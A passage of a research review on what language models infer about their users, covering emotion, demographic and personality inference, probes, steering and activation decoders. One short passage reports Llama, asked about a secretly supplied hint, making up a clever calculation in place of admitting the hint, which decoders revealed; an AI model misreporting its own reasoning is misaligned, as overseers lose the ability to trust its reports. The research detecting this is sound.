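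Li and colleagues tested this more directly by having participants label the emotions in their own social media posts. They compared these labels with those given by language models and human readers, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the labels given that were correct) with recall (the share of the writer's labels that were found). Language models scored 0.40, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other readers scored 0.28. The models outscored the similar readers because they found more of the writers' emotions, with recall of 0.50 against 0.29. Precision was 0.38 for both.

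Agreement was highest when a post named its emotion outright, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which are hard to infer from the words. Other writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

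Studies of models' internal activations can leave out the difficult cases, where a writer's feelings differ from what the words suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 short descriptions of events whose writers had reported their own emotions, choosing from 13 options. In ten open models, copying middle-layer activations from the processing of one description to that of another could transfer the first description's emotion to the model's answer about the second. This is evidence that the models use those activations to name an emotion. But the study analysed only the descriptions for which the model had agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 of them. Its results help explain how a model reaches a correct answer, but cannot show what the model represents in the difficult cases.

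The best evidence on writers' own feelings over time comes from *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025). In one of its datasets, 120 American service workers wrote short essays about how they felt, up to three times a day, during two or more 14-day periods. Each time, they rated their valence (how good or bad they felt) and arousal (how energetic they felt). A second dataset contains essays that 180 people wrote in response to news articles, with scores for empathy and distress. Soni and colleagues trained linear models to predict these ratings and scores from the activations of small language models, then tested the linear models on people whose essays were not in the training data.

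They predicted the rating for each essay, which reflects a passing state, and each person's average rating over all their essays, which they treat as a trait. The table gives the correlations for GPT-2 and for HaRT, a model that carries information about a writer from one text to the next.

| Rating | GPT-2, single essay | GPT-2, person's average | HaRT, single essay | HaRT, person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
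| Valence | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Distress | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Valence was easier to predict as an average across a worker's essays than from one essay. The workers wrote about 84 essays each, and over that many, chance variations in wording and from day to day tend to cancel out. Averaging over a single 14-day period was enough for most of the gain, with a correlation of 0.77 for GPT-2. Empathy, however, was harder to predict as an average, and GPT-2's correlation for average arousal was barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 120 people.

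The results also depended on how the researchers summarised the activations. For GPT-2, averaging over all the tokens of an essay gave a mean correlation of 0.53 across the four person-level ratings, against 0.32 for the last token alone, so clues about the writer were evidently spread through the text. HaRT's dedicated summary of the writer reached only 0.38 by itself, but averaging over the tokens that HaRT had processed with the help of that summary gave 0.60, the best person-level result. A probe applied to only one part of the activations can therefore miss much of what a model encodes about a writer.

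A correlation of 0.75 with a person's average mood is high, but the workers had been asked to write about their feelings. The trait was an average of the moods they described across their essays, so most of it was stated openly in the text. The comparison also covers only models, not simple word counts, so it doesn't show how much the activations add to what is already clear from the words.

### Why sentiment is an easy case

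Evidence supports all four claims for the sentiment that a text expresses. Classifiers that use only word and phrase counts label more than 90% of film reviews correctly, so the information is plainly in the text. Models can report it, and probes find it in their activations. Experiments by Tigges and colleagues show that at least some models use it, although Khan and colleagues' results leave it uncertain how much others do.

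There is weaker evidence that models represent what the writer feels. Soni and colleagues found that essays contain information about their writers' moods and that models' activations encode it, but models' reports match the writers' own labels only modestly. To show that a model uses the writer's feelings, and not just the sentiment the text expresses, researchers would have to study cases where the two differ and steer the model's representation of each separately.

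Sentiment may be easier to infer than other properties of a writer, partly because many common words are positive or negative by themselves, as the correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's embeddings shows. Arousal is less visible in individual words. Its correlation with human ratings in the same embeddings was only 0.18, and Soni and colleagues found it much harder to predict than valence from the same essays. If two aspects of one mood can differ this much, success with sentiment is a poor guide to how well models will infer a lasting trait.

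Nearly every product review expresses an opinion, and Radford and colleagues suspected that the sentiment unit emerged because knowing that opinion helps so much in predicting the rest of the review. Knowing a writer's attitude to risk would rarely help prediction as much.

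## What chat models represent about their users

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that answers in euros has made a helpful assumption about where the user lives. Most research on such assumptions concerns age, gender and other demographic characteristics. Like risk attitudes, these are lasting properties of a person, but they are much easier to check because people can report their age, for example.

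### Probes trained on role-played users

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) continues a project that began in 2024 with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. Few real conversations come with facts about the user, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of an assigned age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the assigned attribute from Llama-2-Chat's activations. They dropped non-binary users from the data, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

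The group used two sets of probes. The reading probes use the activations after an added prompt that asks about the user, and they were right for 94% to 98% of conversations. The control probes, which the group used for steering, use the activations at the end of the user's message and were right for 91% to 96%. The group also built a prototype dashboard that shows users the model's apparent assumptions about them and lets them change those assumptions.

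Garg trained a baseline classifier on the same conversations, using only short sequences of words and characters. It did about as well as the probes, which makes the probes' accuracies look much less impressive.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text baseline | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
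| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Every reading probe scores within the text baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the baseline. Garg uses this baseline as the floor and sets the ceiling to 1, because nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations. Garg calls the gap between the two the headroom. For gender, the headroom is eight percentage points, and the reading probe's two-point lead over the baseline covers about a quarter of it. For age, the headroom is only about two points, or some 10 to 20 conversations in the test set. A few lucky guesses could fill a gap that small, so Garg compares the raw scores here and puts little weight on the fraction of headroom covered.

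The role-played users' turns contained the clues, since a text baseline using only those turns scored 0.91 to 0.98. Garg suspects that some of the clues came from the style of the model playing the user. A text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 when tested on Llama-2-Chat's. Style probably explains part of that drop, but not for gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.77 for gender, barely above the 0.76 of the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's. The users that Llama-2-Chat played may just have given fewer clues. Switching the source of the training data lowered the score by five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status.

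Llama-2-Chat may still have a representation of its users. The role-playing models had instructions to reflect the attribute, so the text contained the answer by design, and Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish such a representation nor rule it out. Neplenbroek and colleagues add that the attribute shows mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote the conversation, so the effect of stereotypes cannot be studied separately.

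Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people, not only on role-played data. Without further training, the probes predicted the commenters' self-reported gender with 89.5% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, and of a classifier that uses only the text of the same comments.

### What steering adds

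A word-count classifier run on the user's text can match a probe's accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Researchers can test that with the probe but not the classifier, because the probe's weights define a direction in the activations that can be used to change the model's answers.

Chen and colleagues moved the activations along these directions while models answered 120 requests. They report that this had the same effect on the answers as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually changed the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested changed gradually too. The group has since studied several open chatbots and concludes that the representation of the user plays a causal role in all of them.

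The directions therefore influence the answers, but steering doesn't establish what the directions represent. Viegas (2024), a member of the group, raised this doubt in a talk about the project. The socioeconomic probe classifies the writer of "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it could be detecting an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. If the direction represented only expensive things, pushing the activations along it would still raise the prices of the suggestions, even in a model that didn't represent the user at all.

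### Separating the user from the words

A better test is to train a probe on one kind of clue and apply it to another, so that it can't rely on familiar wording. Garg did this with probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly judged about 97% of Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same comparisons correctly judged about 49%, which is no better than chance.

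In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users state their gender, race and class outright. Each message also mentions somebody with different characteristics, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe that only looked for the word "rich" would fail. In the three largest of the four open models tested, the probes had an AUC above 0.98. AUC is the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that counted pairs of words, such as "I'm poor", might also do well on these messages.

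The results are more informative for messages in which users mentioned only a name, an occupation or a favourite thing. When users named their occupation, the probe's gender score in Alibaba's Qwen3 had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States, compared with 0.82 and 0.79 in two other models. The class scores followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70, 0.43 and 0.40. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probes with a survey in which Americans had placed sports, foods, vehicles and other items on scales of gender, race and class. The probes' scores in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS matched the respondents' ordering for about 80% of pairs of items on gender and race, and 68% on class, compared with 50% expected by chance.

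"I'm a woman" shares almost no wording with "I'm a nurse", so surface features can't easily explain these results. They suggest that the models connect different clues to a common representation of gender. That representation is a statistical association, though. For OLMo 2, a model with public training data, the gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among people described in those occupations in the training text. A man and a woman who each say only that they are nurses will get the same score, which will be wrong for one of them.

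Some of these associations affect the advice that models give. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then put the user's favourite sports in the system prompt, as a chatbot's memory feature might, and asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one. It chose the male occupation 83% of the time when the sports were male-associated and 63% when they were female-associated. The model may have inferred the user's gender, or it may link certain sports directly to certain jobs. Outsiders cannot probe GPT-5's activations to find out which.

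### When clues contradict the user

Users can correct a model's wrong assumption by describing themselves, but models do not always retain the description. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on users' introductions, which either stated a group or gave no information, so the probes could not learn stereotypes from that data. The researchers then applied the probes over six more rounds of template-based conversation.

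If those rounds were neutral, the probes still identified the stated group at the end of more than 90% of conversations with Llama 3.1, but accuracy for age in OLMo 2 had dropped to 67%. Stereotypes of a different group reduced accuracy more, especially in Gemma 2. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probes picked the group suggested by the user's interests in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probes assigned some users the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

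The models' answers changed less than one might expect from these figures. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points. Steering toward the stated group made that group the most probable of the candidates in more than 77% of conversations, but steering too strongly produced answers that consisted only of the group's name.

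The probes' output also may not reflect a settled belief. Like the reading probes of Chen and colleagues, they use activations taken after an added sentence, in this case "I think the race of this user is", and that sentence may prompt a guess the model would not otherwise have made. In neutral conversations with users who had said nothing about their age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child". Gemma's results for the other attributes grew more random with each round.

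Still, the experiment identifies a risk for any agent that relies on what it has inferred about a user. If users' descriptions of their own caution lose their influence as easily, a user who called herself careful and then asked several questions about skydiving might get investment advice meant for someone less cautious.

### Conversations with real people

Templated and role-played conversations contain far more clues about the user than most people's conversations do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of conversations with real people who had reported their own characteristics. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset supplied another 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

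The researchers gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and asked it to pick a group for each characteristic of the user. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were about controversial subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| Characteristic | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
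| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. On education it did no better than picking a group at random. It chose common groups too often, including men, native speakers and people aged 18 to 34. The researchers used a single prompt and switched off the model's reasoning mode to save computation, so it might have done better with reasoning on.

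Probes of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, found some information about every characteristic. They beat both the majority baseline and random guessing in some of the later layers, except for education in Gemma on PRISM. But even the best scores were low, at about 40 out of 100 on a version of F1 that weights all groups equally, and about 70 when a probe had to separate only two equally common groups. English proficiency was again the easiest characteristic, perhaps because it affects how people write about any subject. Accuracies on role-played users were above 90%, but these lower scores suggest that those results reflect the role-played conversations more than what models can infer from ordinary ones.

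A model may treat people differently even if it cannot infer who is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers. When recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

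The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of these differences, ahead of emotion, politeness, readability and the user's demographics. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job searches. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why Llama recommended slightly lower salaries for them on average. The model can produce that difference without guessing the user's age.

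How much topic explains depends on how finely one measures it. The Community Alignment conversations fall under 560 opening prompts, and a statistical model that included topic and the other features accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations for that dataset. PRISM has only 22 broad topics. For two PRISM users from the same group, Gemma's recommendations differed by $1,483 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,677 if they had not. Belonging to different groups added only $25 to the same-topic difference and $4 to the different-topic difference. Topic therefore mattered more than group membership, but most of the difference between two users remained even when they shared both. Topic also accounted for only part of the group differences, since adding it to the statistical models reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 15%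 on average.

Researchers could easily mistake a model's response to a topic for an inference about the user's risk attitude. A model that gives cautious advice after a conversation about insurance may be responding only to the topic, in which case it would give a gambler discussing insurance the same advice. To show that the model had inferred an attitude, researchers would have to compare users with different risk attitudes who discuss the same topic.

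Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that a language model had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 to infer users' characteristics from the rest. It reached an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, all well above the majority baseline and a classifier using simple features. Country was probably the easiest because a message in Portuguese points to Brazil even after personal details are removed.

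The errors were systematic. Llama misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It misjudged the country of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian ones, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it repeatedly assumed that users who discussed technical subjects were men, that technically skilled users were Westerners, that users with fluent English were American and that users with contemporary interests were young. The inference works well for people who fit these assumptions and fails for the rest, so the model's average score is a poor guide to how far to trust its inferences about a particular user.

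The ChatGPT users' longer histories may partly explain why these results differ from Kimi's on PRISM. But most of the signal for gender and country was already present in the first 5% of a history, though that can still be many conversations for a heavy user. The kind of conversation may also matter, because the ChatGPT users were chatting for their own purposes, while many PRISM participants were told to discuss their values or something controversial. Both studies tested what a model concludes when asked to profile a user, and it may never draw such conclusions while answering that user's questions.

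### Decoders that answer questions about the user

A model's answers depend on what it infers about the user, even if the inference is wrong, and a probe trained on users' true attributes may miss that inference. Choi and colleagues therefore define a model's revealed belief as the user attribute that its answers presuppose. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. The idea parallels revealed preference, and one could apply it to risk attitudes by checking whether a model recommends savings accounts or shares to a user.

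To collect examples, Choi and colleagues listed 80 attributes, from marital status to how often a person exercises. For each attribute, they generated system prompts (background instructions a chatbot reads before the user's message) and user questions whose best answer depends on the attribute. For example, one system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. A second language model judged which attribute each answer assumed. The researchers kept only the examples in which the answer fitted the system prompt, and fitted it more than it would have by default. This left about 79,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for the 70B version.

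They used these examples to train a decoder, following a method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). The decoder is a copy of the chatbot with some additional training. It receives the chatbot's activations in place of ordinary text, along with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. The activations come only from the user's message, so the decoder cannot read the attribute off the system prompt. Unlike an ordinary probe, it can also answer questions about attributes it was not trained on.

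On PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot itself. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender. This supports the distinction between what a model assumes about a user and what is true.

The decoder did not always do better than direct questions. Asking the 8B model directly often worked well, especially with multiple-choice questions, and on some artificial descriptions of users it beat a decoder that had not been trained on the attributes in question. The decoder's lead was clearest for gender, which chatbots may be reluctant to discuss. The 70B model named the right gender for 26% of PRISM users when asked an open question and 6% when asked a multiple-choice one, while its decoder was right for 47%. However,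 always guessing the most common gender would be right for about 50% of PRISM conversations.

Revealed beliefs were also hard to measure in real conversations. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female, whoever the user was. They found only two requests suitable for measuring the smaller model's beliefs about gender, one for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and one for an obituary, and used only conversations in which both indicated the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the other attributes or for the larger model. A model may not have one fixed belief about a user that all its answers reflect.

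The researchers also tested whether the chatbot uses the information the decoders found. They adjusted the activations until the decoder changed its answer, say from "female" to "male", and then checked whether the chatbot's responses changed to match. The responses usually did when the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read only one middle layer was about as accurate, but adjusting the activations to change its answer had much less effect on the chatbot.

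In another test, Choi and colleagues identified small sets of units in the chatbot that pushed it toward a particular country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one example, an artificial user cannot start the day without kimchi stew, and the chatbot has to fill in the "country" field of a biography. Turning up the France units made "France" a more likely entry, and the decoder's answer shifted along with the chatbot's, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the decoder predicted the effect of an intervention chosen without it.

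*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a similar search in which users mention a fact about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym. The paper calls its examples relatively contrived because the biography form forces the model to state a gender, religion or occupation. The model may not have inferred that attribute before it was asked to state it.

A decoder can give wrong answers in fluent sentences, and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the answers easier to check. The first part of the system reduces the activations at each token to 16 active "concepts" from a list of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. The first part does not receive the question, so it has to pass on generally useful information. The researchers trained both parts to predict the continuation of ordinary web text from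 Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They then trained the decoder further on questions about 78 of the 80 user attributes, leaving out gender and age for testing.

With enough web text, the system read gender and age about as accurately as a decoder with access to the full activations. But its answers are not always easy to verify from the concepts. In one example with a female user, the active concepts included words such as "girl" and "she". In an example with a male user, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which fit the answer but are hardly a representation of the user's gender.

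Huang and colleagues' clearest comparison of their decoders with direct questions was an arithmetic test that was not about users. They put the answer to a difficult question in the prompt as a secret hint, then asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut. Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, whereas the decoders often revealed the hint. Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar gap in *Reading Between the Prompts* between models' direct answers about a user and their activations.

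In the test of users' attributes, the system prompt states the attribute. The examples come from the same collection that Choi and colleagues built. In the example with the female user, the system prompt reads "Known detail: user = woman", and the user then asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder therefore had to recover a fact that the chatbot had just received, which is much easier than recovering one that the chatbot had to infer from the user's own words.

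## Traits inferred from people's writing and checked against their own answers

Testing what a model can infer from a person's own words requires real people who write or talk and also fill in a questionnaire. Most of these studies use the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions. Like risk attitudes, these traits last, vary by degree and seldom come up explicitly in conversation, so they are a better guide than gender or nationality to what a model might learn about someone's caution.

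In the questionnaires, people rate how well statements such as "tends to be lazy" describe them, and their answers are combined into a score for each trait. The scores reflect how people see themselves, so if they misjudge themselves, a model that judges them correctly will look wrong.

### Drawing a trait out or picking it up in passing

How much a conversation reveals about someone's personality depends heavily on what the chatbot asks. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then complete a 60-item questionnaire. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to work out their Big Five traits without letting them notice. For others, it was told either to get to know them or only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored every transcript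 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The last column of the table converts the mean correlation into how many people in 100 such scores would place on the correct side of the average, assuming normal distributions.

| Chatbot's instructions | Mean r | Range over traits and user groups | Correct side of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65 |
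| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54 |

All three groups took the same questionnaire and the same model scored them, so the difference must come mainly from what the conversations contained. The researchers also told half the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, but these instructions made no significant difference. Participants found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, so they had little reason to suspect it.

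The bottom row comes closest to an assistant that learns about its user while doing something else. Its correlation of 0.12 explains little more than 1% of the variation between people. The figure is also uncertain, because each combination of chatbot and user instructions had only about 94 participants. In a group of that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.17 to pass the significance test that Peters and colleagues used, and only some traits' correlations did. The study may understate what a chatbot could learn over time, since 15 messages from a paid volunteer are far fewer than most regular users write in a month.

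*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used more direct questioning. Each of the 33 participants had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every conversation opened with a prepared question aimed at one trait, such as whether the participant would rather be alone or call a friend after a long and exhausting day. A model then scored all 20 of a participant's transcripts together. Correlations between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With 33 participants, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64, so the study can't establish which traits are easier to assess.

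The question about calling a friend closely resembles a questionnaire item, so the result mostly indicates that people describe themselves similarly in both formats. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence that traits can be inferred from unrelated conversation. Extraversion had the highest correlation, yet its average score from the chat differed significantly from its average on the questionnaire. A method can therefore rank people fairly well and still misjudge how extraverted they are. Participants rated both sets of scores as about equally accurate, but people can be satisfied with two descriptions that disagree.

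The simplest way to elicit a user's risk attitude is to ask for a rating from 0 to 10, as Clatterbuck and colleagues propose. An agent that asked a few good follow-up questions might do better, but it would then be interviewing the user, who would no longer be spared the effort of answering.

### Long answers about other things

Interviews on another subject fall between these extremes, because people talk about themselves at length but nobody is trying to bring out their personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews from research on how people adjust to stress. Interviewers asked about the previous day, a difficult situation and how the person was coping with it, and recent good and bad events. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model scored the transcripts of the 518 people who had also completed a ten-item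 questionnaire.

The highest correlation was 0.27, for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". For a whole trait, the highest was GPT-4.1 mini's 0.25 for conscientiousness. The same model reached 0.13 for agreeableness and less than 0.07 for the other three traits. The published version of the study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-5 mini, which did no better. Telling the models to reason step by step before giving a score did not help. These were small or mid-sized models from late 2024 and 2025, so the best current ones may do better.

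GPT-4.1 mini gave nearly the same trait scores each of the three times it processed 50 of the transcripts. Different models also gave fairly similar scores, with agreement of 0.54 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical scores, so the models weren't guessing at random. Their scores agreed far more with one another than with the speakers' own answers. The models apparently formed similar impressions of each speaker from the transcripts, but those impressions had little to do with how the speakers answered.

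Part of the reason may be that the models mistook temporary states for lasting traits. The *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describe a student who had just spent a week being recruited into a sorority. She talked about friends, dinners and dancing, and GPT-5 mini scored her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while she had rated herself at 2.0. The model wrote in its explanation that recruitment week strongly affects behaviour, but it did not adjust the score for this.

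More text helped only up to a point. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini only about the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With about 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, brought no consistent further gain. A longer account of the same difficult fortnight may add little about how the person behaves the rest of the year.

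Prompted models did better with transcripts of speech. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts from one group of people who had said aloud whatever came to mind and another who had recorded daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which is evidence that they capture more than how people fill in a personality questionnaire. However, the study did not compare the models with judgments by the participants' friends or family, as the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* points out.

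In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper on the stress interviews, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues describe the agreement that Wright and colleagues found as moderate. They suggest that people's unconstrained accounts may reveal more than their answers to set questions. Diaries also cover several days, so one unusually sociable or miserable day matters less. Soni and colleagues found the same benefit from averaging when they predicted how good or bad service workers generally felt.

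Social media posts also cover many occasions, but they have produced lower correlations than the best conversations. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from people's Facebook updates, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) found correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, even after combining several models and points in time.

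Wright and colleagues likewise found that the average of the seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to one model but keeps those they share. If each of k models correlates with the questionnaire at r, and the models correlate with one another at c, their average correlates with the questionnaire at:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

If seven models' estimates of a trait each correlate at 0.30 with people's own answers and at 0.30 with one another, the average of the estimates correlates at 0.47 with those answers. If the estimates instead correlate at 0.65 with one another, roughly the level of agreement in the interview study, the average reaches only 0.36, and adding more similar models could not raise it above 0.37.

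### Models trained on people's answers

All the models so far received instructions but no examples of people with known scores. Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the transcripts and questionnaire scores of about 80% of the interviewees and tested them on the remaining 104 or so. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same settings. They also used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers, and fitted a regression that predicted the traits from those numbers. The table compares the correlations from both methods with those of GPT-5 mini, which received only a prompt.

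| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Embedding and regression | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 and −0.14 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that the interviews contain a lot of information about conscientiousness and agreeableness, but models can use it only if they learn how it relates to the questionnaire. That is plausible, since a model that has seen no examples has to guess how a firefighter who talks about his sons and the gym would rate his own thoroughness.

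The correlation could also come from differences between groups of participants. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The questions differed between studies, so a model can easily identify which study a transcript belongs to. If the groups had different average scores, a trained model could achieve a good correlation by predicting each group's average, without detecting any differences between people in the same group. A baseline that used only the name of the study would show how much of the correlation comes from this.

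Two other results make that baseline more desirable. Zhu and colleagues repeated the regression with a smaller embedding model and varied the number of people in the training data. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 after training on only 82 people and 0.48 after training on 414. A model should need many examples to learn subtle signs of personality, but a few dozen are enough to distinguish firefighters from students. The researchers suggest the decline could also have occurred because they did not tune the regression's settings.

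The other result comes from a preprint a year earlier, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), where the same small embedding model and type of regression gave a correlation of only 0.07 for conscientiousness. No method there exceeded 0.26. Chance differences between two test groups of about 100 people would rarely produce a gap as large as 0.07 to 0.48, so a change in how the researchers processed the data probably contributed. Until someone repeats the analysis within a single group of people, the correlations around 0.7 are weak evidence about what a model could learn from an individual.

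*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) provides the best evidence on trained models and ordinary chatbot use. The researchers collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to place users in one of three classes for each trait. The model beat random guessing for some traits and some kinds of conversation. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a top accuracy of 61%. Accuracy was highest for agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and improved with longer histories.

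The classifier predicted conscientiousness poorly, although that trait was the easiest to predict from the stress interviews. How easy a trait is to predict evidently depends on the kind of text and the people in the sample, so there may be no general ranking of traits from easy to hard.

Cögendez and colleagues' most striking figure is for extraversion. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy improved by 44% relative to the baseline. This does not mean that the classifier was right 44% of the time, or that it gained 44 percentage points. If the three classes were equally common, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and a relative gain of 44% would raise that to 48%:

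33.3% × 1.44 = 48%

The gain would be under 15 percentage points, and the classifier would still be wrong about more than half of the users. The maximum accuracy of 61% is also hard to judge without knowing the majority baseline.

The topic probably matters for the same reason the chatbot's instructions did in the experiment by Peters and colleagues. People asking for relationship advice describe how they behave with others, while people asking for help with a spreadsheet have no reason to. Still, five traits and many kinds of conversation make many combinations to test, and the best result will usually look somewhat better than it would in new data.

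### Guesses pulled toward the average

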